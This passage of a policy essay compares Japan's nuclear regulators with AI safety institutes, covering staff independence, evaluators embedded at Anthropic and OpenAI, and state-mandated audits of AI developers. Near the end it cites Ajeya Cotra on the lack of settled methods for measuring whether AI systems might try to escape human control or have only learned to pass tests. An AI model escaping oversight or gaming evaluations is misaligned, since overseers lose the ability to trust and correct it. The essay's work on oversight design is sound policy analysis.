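Japan's ban on transfers to ministries that promote the regulated industry is a poor model for technical staff at AI institutes, because few of them came from such a ministry and most who leave would go to companies. A long ban on working for AI companies would probably put off many of the people the institutes need. The institutes could instead keep new staff from working on their former employer's models for a year or two, avoid secondments from companies, and publish where people go when they leave, though nobody has shown that these measures would be enough.

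The ban is more relevant to where an institute sits in government. DSIT houses both AISI and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI. In the US, the commerce secretary has made CAISI the AI industry's main contact in government, according to NIST. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), a paper on AI in nuclear work, attributes regulatory capture in many sectors to this kind of weak separation.

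For now the conflict matters less than it did at METI, because AISI and CAISI mainly test models and advise, and don't grant licences. It would matter much more if they became regulators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of them law. All three would set up the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One department would then be responsible for both promoting an industry and stopping its products, the arrangement Japan abolished in 2012.

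### Evaluators inside companies, and audits

Governments already rely on outside specialists, as NISA relied on JNES. According to METR, it works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. JNES had a public budget and duties set by law, whereas a company can refuse to work with METR. An institute also needs staff who can use what its outside specialists know. NISA failed to use JNES's work on flood hazards.

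Evaluators are starting to work inside AI companies. Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but can still require them to remove sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed this but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

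Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors some governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, which METR has disclosed. The objection about authority is stronger. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show some independence of judgement, but Anthropic can still dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

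The SAFE AI Act, one of the three American proposals, would remove that weakness by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Japan's resident inspectors had free access to the Hamaoka plant but did not look at the team that rigged the earthquake data, which suggests that being on site is not enough.

Government evaluators would therefore need the right to choose which teams, meetings and records to look at, including the teams that test models for danger. They would also face the dilemma behind NISA's short postings, because evaluators who stay with one company may get too close to it, while those who move often may never understand its systems. Pairing a long-serving evaluator with one who moves between companies might reduce both risks, though Japan did not try this.

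Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits would be much more frequent than Japan's safety reviews of reactors, which took place every ten years. But the Japanese reviews became weaker when NISA's inspectors started checking that the operator had followed the procedure and stopped collecting its risk calculations. AI audits could become weaker in the same way if auditors only check that a company followed its own safety policy.

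Auditors could avoid this by repeating a random sample of the company's safety tests, as the NRA could have done at Hamaoka, though companies might object to the cost or want to protect secrets. It would also help to prevent companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, which they may do whenever private evaluators compete for their business.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that a Japanese reactor needing a conformity review stays shut until the NRA approves it, while an AI company can usually release a model unless someone stops it. The reactor's operator therefore has to persuade the regulator, whereas a delay by AISI or CAISI does the company little harm. Even the EU AI Office has to act against a model instead of waiting for an application. Most AI institutes have no equivalent to the NRA's refusal at Tsuruga.

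AI also lacks settled rules like the one on active faults that the NRA applied at Tsuruga. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on the available tests. Japan's experience with tsunami predictions suggests that companies will develop these methods if governments don't. The AI institutes may have more influence than NISA did if they develop their own tests now.

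Nuclear regulators also have far more time than AI institutes. The NRA took nine years to reject Tsuruga's application, and a reactor changes little in nine years. METR took eleven weeks to study Anthropic, and its main finding was that the work it was measuring was speeding up. An institute can't train evaluators over five to ten years, as the NRA planned for its part-time students, because much of what they learned would be out of date before they finished. It will probably have to keep hiring people who have recently worked at AI companies, even though this makes it harder to stay independent of those companies.
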